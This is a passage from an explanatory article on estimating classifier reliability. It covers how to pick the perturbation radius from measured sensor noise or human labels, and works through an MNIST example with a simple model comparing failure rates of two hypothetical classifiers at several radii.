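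Gopinath and colleagues developed the method to choose regions for formal verification. They tested it on MNIST and on a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions, and found some regions in which the network never changed its output. In others, they could rule out only particular wrong outputs. This can still be useful, because a proof that a traffic-light classifier never outputs green in a red region excludes the most dangerous error, even if the classifier sometimes outputs yellow there.

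Clusters are unlikely to help much with photographs. Images of the same class are hardly closer together in pixel values than images of different classes, so the algorithm would probably have to keep dividing the clusters until most contained only a few images.

### Measuring noise and asking people

If inputs in the same cell differ only by noise, as both reliability papers assume, the assessor could measure the noise and derive the radius from it. Suppose repeated photographs of a still scene show normally distributed noise, independent for each pixel value, with a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps. In 99% of CIFAR-sized images, all 3,072 values would stay within about 9 steps of their noise-free level, which gives a radius of 0.036. This is about a third of r, so it is compatible with the measured separation.

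Sampling evenly would still exaggerate the noise, because values spread evenly within 9 steps have a standard deviation of more than 5 steps, compared with 2 for the noise itself. It would be better to draw the test points from the measured noise and use r only to check that their labels are safe. Images also vary for reasons other than sensor noise. A small sideways shift or a change in lighting can move an image much further than 0.036, and tests at that radius would not show how the classifier performs on such images.

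Human labels can check the single-label assumption more directly. An assessor could draw random points from balls at several candidate radii, ask people to label them, and keep the largest radius at which the labels almost never change. If 3,000 points from different balls all keep the label of their centre, the share that changes is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labels, which defeats much of the purpose of the assumption. People also need a "can't tell" option, because a forced guess would hide the images for which no label is correct.

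### A worked choice for MNIST

Whichever rule the assessor uses, recomputing the failure rate at other radii shows how much it depends on the radius. Dong and colleagues did this for CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its estimated reliability fell as the radius grew. They did not report the same analysis for their image classifiers.

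For MNIST, the estimated r of 0.369 sets the upper limit. There is little reason to go above 0.3, because people read a different digit in about a fifth of the images that researchers had deliberately altered within that radius. If the scanner in the planned application adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, all 784 pixel values stay within 0.087 of their true values in 99% of images. The assessor would round this up to a main radius of 0.1, and would also analyse radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the last of which gives the ordinary error rate.

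A simple model shows what the results might look like. Let the straight-line distance from an image to the classifier's boundary follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and count it as negative for misclassified images. Even sampling in a ball of radius ε moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. The failure rate is then

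$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2/3}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The table compares two imaginary classifiers. Both have an error rate of 2.35% without noise, like the MNIST network that Dong and colleagues tested, but the average distance to the boundary is 1.5 for classifier A and 0.5 for classifier B.

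| Radius | Failure rate, classifier A | Failure rate, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| 0.1 | 2.38% | 2.64% |
| 0.2 | 2.48% | 3.55% |
| 0.3 | 2.64% | 5.09% |

Tripling the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the estimate by 11% for A and by 93% for B. If the application requires a failure rate below 3%, A passes at every radius, so the assessor need not defend 0.1 in much detail. B passes at 0.1 but fails at 0.2, so the claim for B depends on the noise measurements. The assessor would have to show that the scanner's noise stays within 0.1 and will remain there as the scanner ages.
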